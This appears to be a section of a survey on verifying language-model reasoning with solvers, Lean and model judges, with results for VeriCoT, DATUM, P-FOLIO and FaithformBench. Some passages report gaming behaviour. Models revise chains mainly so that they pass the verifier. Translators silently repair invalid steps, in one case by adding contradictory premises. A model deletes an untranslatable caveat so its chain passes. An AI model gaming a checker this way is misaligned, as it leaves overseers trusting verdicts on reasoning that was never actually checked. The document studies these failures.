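| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, passing chains | Right answers, failing chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
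| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing is a good sign that the answer is correct on ProofWriter, whose sentences are already close to logic. On BioASQ it is little evidence about the answer, because the 2.9-point gap is smaller than the standard error for the roughly 86 chains that passed. None of these figures measures how many faulty steps VeriCoT catches, because the researchers compared its verdicts with final answers.

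Without generated premises, only 0.6% to 3.3% of chains passed, which shows how much ordinary reasoning leaves unstated. After the model revised its chains using the error reports, pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Accuracy changed by less than two points on each dataset and fell slightly on ProofWriter, so the revisions mainly made the chains easier to verify.

### Mixing exact checks with a language model

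Some systems use exact methods only for the parts of a chain that suit those methods. *VeryTrace* executes calculations and compares the results with the values in the chain. For a deduction, it sends a language model the premises, the claim and the name of the rule used, such as the rule that if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true. It puts steps that fit none of its rules in a general category called "direct deduction".

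The solver's benefit depends on how much of the reasoning is calculation. The table compares the full system with a version in which a language model did all the checking. Both could revise a rejected chain up to five times. CLUTRR contains questions about family relationships in short stories.

| Task | Calculation steps checked by execution | Accuracy, full system | Accuracy, language model only |
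|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 80.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Robot planning, small grid | 62.3% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Robot planning, large grid | 71.2% | 82.0% | 77.0% |
| CLUTRR | 2.8% | 69.4% | 67.9% |

The AIME set has 30 problems, so the gap there is two problems. Execution also doesn't show whether a calculation is the right one for the question. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, the checker accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the valid ones.

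*DATUM* (Wang, 2026) applies exact checks to questions about maps. A language model turns the reasoning into typed statements, such as the distance between two places, and links each one to the statements it depends on. A fixed program then recomputes every statement from the map data without using values from other steps, so an early error can't make a later error look right. This amounts to checking each claim against the base claims alone, which works here because the program can do the whole calculation.

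DATUM also handles vague wording. One question asks for the direction of Copenhagen's Little Mermaid statue from the central station, with the four main compass points as options. The compass bearing is 44.0°, just inside the northern quarter, but the difference in longitude is larger than the difference in latitude, which suggests east. DATUM checks the answer "north" under both readings and reports that it holds only under the bearing.

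Wang tested DATUM on 585 solutions by GPT-4o, of which 158 had wrong conclusions. These are the results with GPT-6 Sol as the translator or judge:

| Method | Solutions decided | Accepted conclusions that were wrong | F1 for wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each step | 95.4% | 7.5% | 0.67 |
| The same, combined with solving the problem again | 78.8% | 5.3% | 0.80 |
| DATUM | 86.7% | 1.1% | 0.95 |

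The F1 scores cover only the solutions on which each method reached a verdict. DATUM also computes the answer, so part of its lead comes from solving the problem rather than checking the reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the translation, DATUM reached a verdict on only 65.3% of the solutions, and its F1 fell to 0.87. The checking program was the same, so the drop came from the translation.

To test the checking of steps separately, Wang also changed one value in each of 283 solutions but left the correct conclusions unchanged. DATUM found 90% of the changed steps and rejected none of the conclusions. The step-by-step judge found 81% of the changed steps but rejected 24% of the conclusions.

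Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, propose a general order for checking argument graphs, which link claims to the reasons for and against them. Simple programs would first look for structural faults, such as a claim that indirectly supports itself, and a solver would then test the logic. A language model would judge only what those tools can't decide. Cases still in doubt would go to a debate between models, and finally to a human.

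The researchers have so far tested only the structural checks, not the solver stage. They damaged graphs of 112 short texts and gave them to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which caught at least 96% of each kind of fault. But it also objected to 9.8% of the undamaged graphs, and on 6.2% its verdict changed between identical runs. A simple program made neither mistake and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for Gemini.

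### Checking derivations that people wrote

A solver can also check the human reasoning that researchers use as a reference. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) did this for P-FOLIO, a set of logic problems with human-written solutions in which each step cites the premises or earlier steps it relies on. The dataset has formulas for the problems but not for the steps, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to translate the steps into formulas. They instructed it to use only the problem's symbols and not to correct anything. Z3 then tested each step using only the premises its author had cited.

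Of 386 derivations, 202 (52.3%) passed in full. All 386 together contained 1,514 steps, and o3-mini produced a usable formula for 1,371 of them. Of those, 66 had structural problems, most often because they cited a step missing from the dataset. Z3 tested the remaining 1,305, of which 1,075 passed and 230 failed.

To find out why, Ansari and Liza retested the failed steps with all of the problem's premises, then manually examined the 39 that still failed.

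| Cause of failure | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted or wrongly cited premise | 191 | The step calls Heinrich Schmidt a German politician in two parliaments, but cites only the premise about the parliaments |
| Invalid inference | 21 | A premise rules out that a song has several properties together, and the step concludes that it lacks one of them |
| Mismatch between sentence and formula | 18 | The text calls Bob a businessman, but the formula says only "business person" |

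Errors in o3-mini's translation caused 11 of the 18 mismatches, and errors in the dataset's own formulas caused the other seven. Only 21 of the 1,305 tested steps, or 1.6%, were errors in human reasoning.

If a benchmark used such derivations as ground truth and counted every human step as following from the premises it cites, a perfect judge would appear to raise false alarms on 17.6% of steps. If the judge were given all the premises, the figure would be 3.0%. A benchmark that scores citations would also penalise a model for citing a premise that the human author needed but left out.

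The formulas for the problems were less reliable than the human steps. Of 763 problems with readable formulas and a true or false label, 354 had premises that didn't support the label. In 45 of these, the formulas used inconsistent names for the same thing. Ansari and Liza excluded all 354, so their pass rates describe the cleaner part of the dataset. They recommend examining the reference too when a result disagrees with it, but they didn't measure how much such errors have distorted published results.

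A pass is not conclusive either. The researchers compared 50 passing steps with their formulas and judged 46 translations faithful. From this sample, the true rate of faithful translations could plausibly be between 81% and 97%.

### Proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Lean apply the accept-and-build rule in its strictest form. *ProofBridge* (2025) explains that Lean keeps a list of open goals, each with the premises available for proving it. The user enters a command that replaces a goal with simpler ones, and Lean either accepts the command or reports an error at that point. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. Unlike Z3, which searches for an answer by itself, Lean relies on a person or an AI system to find the proof.

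In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. Anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whatever produced the proof. This is the main difference from Danus, where a language model decides whether each fact enters the graph. However, Bąba and Chudziak note that even mature proof checkers have had bugs that let invalid proofs through. Lean also keeps track of which assumptions are in force, so it avoids the trouble an entailment checker has with assumptions introduced by "suppose".

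A kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the intended one. Wang cites a 2026 case in which a kernel confirmed a statement that was related to one of Paul Erdős's problems but wasn't the intended one.

Lean also requires much smaller steps than people write. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates university students' proofs into Lean and returns the results in ordinary language. The tool splits each sentence into small units and marks each unit as a declaration or an assertion. Declarations, such as a new assumption, always pass, while assertions need a proof. Students can click on a step to see how the tool interpreted it.

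A translator that repairs flawed arguments is helpful in most uses of Lean, where the goal is to prove the theorem. Guo and colleagues point out that silent repair defeats the purpose of their tool, since students would be told that reasoning they never wrote was correct. Silent repair also defeats the purpose of any other system that checks reasoning chains.

### How faithful the translations are

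In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured how often silent repair happens. They took steps from ProcessBench that people had marked as correct and altered each one to make it invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the prover proves an altered step, the translator has almost certainly changed the step's meaning. The prover doesn't settle every statement, so the method gives a minimum rate of unfaithful translation.

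All four models trained specifically for translation often turned invalid steps into provable statements. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so much less. Among the specialised models, those that handled correct steps best were also the most likely to repair wrong ones. In one case, a specialised model declared x to be a whole number in a problem where 3ˣ = 5. No whole number satisfies that equation, so the premises contradicted each other and the false conclusion could be proved from them.

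In the faulty fraction chain, a translator with this habit might write 2/5 where the text has 3/5. The solver would then accept step 3, and the checker would miss the ungrounded error.

One defence is to translate the formula back into ordinary language. *HERMES* (2025) requires each Lean statement to compile, translates it back and asks a model whether the result means the same as the original step. But models are poor at spotting subtle differences. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to match the phrases of a text with the parts of its formal version and flag the defects. The best, GPT-6 Astra, had an F1 of 47.8% for defects, and it found every defect in only 4.5% of the items that had two or more.

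Error messages from Lean don't solve this problem, because a wrong formula can be grammatical. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), models translated a logic textbook. Letting them work as agents over several rounds made more of their output compile but didn't raise the share that passed.

These results look much worse than the 92% that Ansari and Liza found, but the tasks differ. P-FOLIO's steps are short sentences, and the symbols for them already exist. In a textbook, the meaning of a definition can depend on conventions from several pages earlier.

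### What resists translation

Some steps can't be translated well into ordinary first-order logic, the language of "and", "not", "if" and "for all" that most of these systems use. In a tax case, VeriCoT couldn't translate a remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", because its logic can't express possibility. The model removed the remark, and the chain passed. The answer didn't need this remark, but deleting a caveat can do harm when the conclusion depends on it.

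Inferences that are likely but not certain are even harder for a solver to judge. If Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches outside at sunset, most readers accept that she is going for an evening run. A solver can prove this only with a rule such as "everyone who does both goes for a run", which is false. The translator has to choose between rejecting a reasonable inference and adding a false premise that later steps can use. An entailment model can avoid this choice by giving the step an intermediate score.
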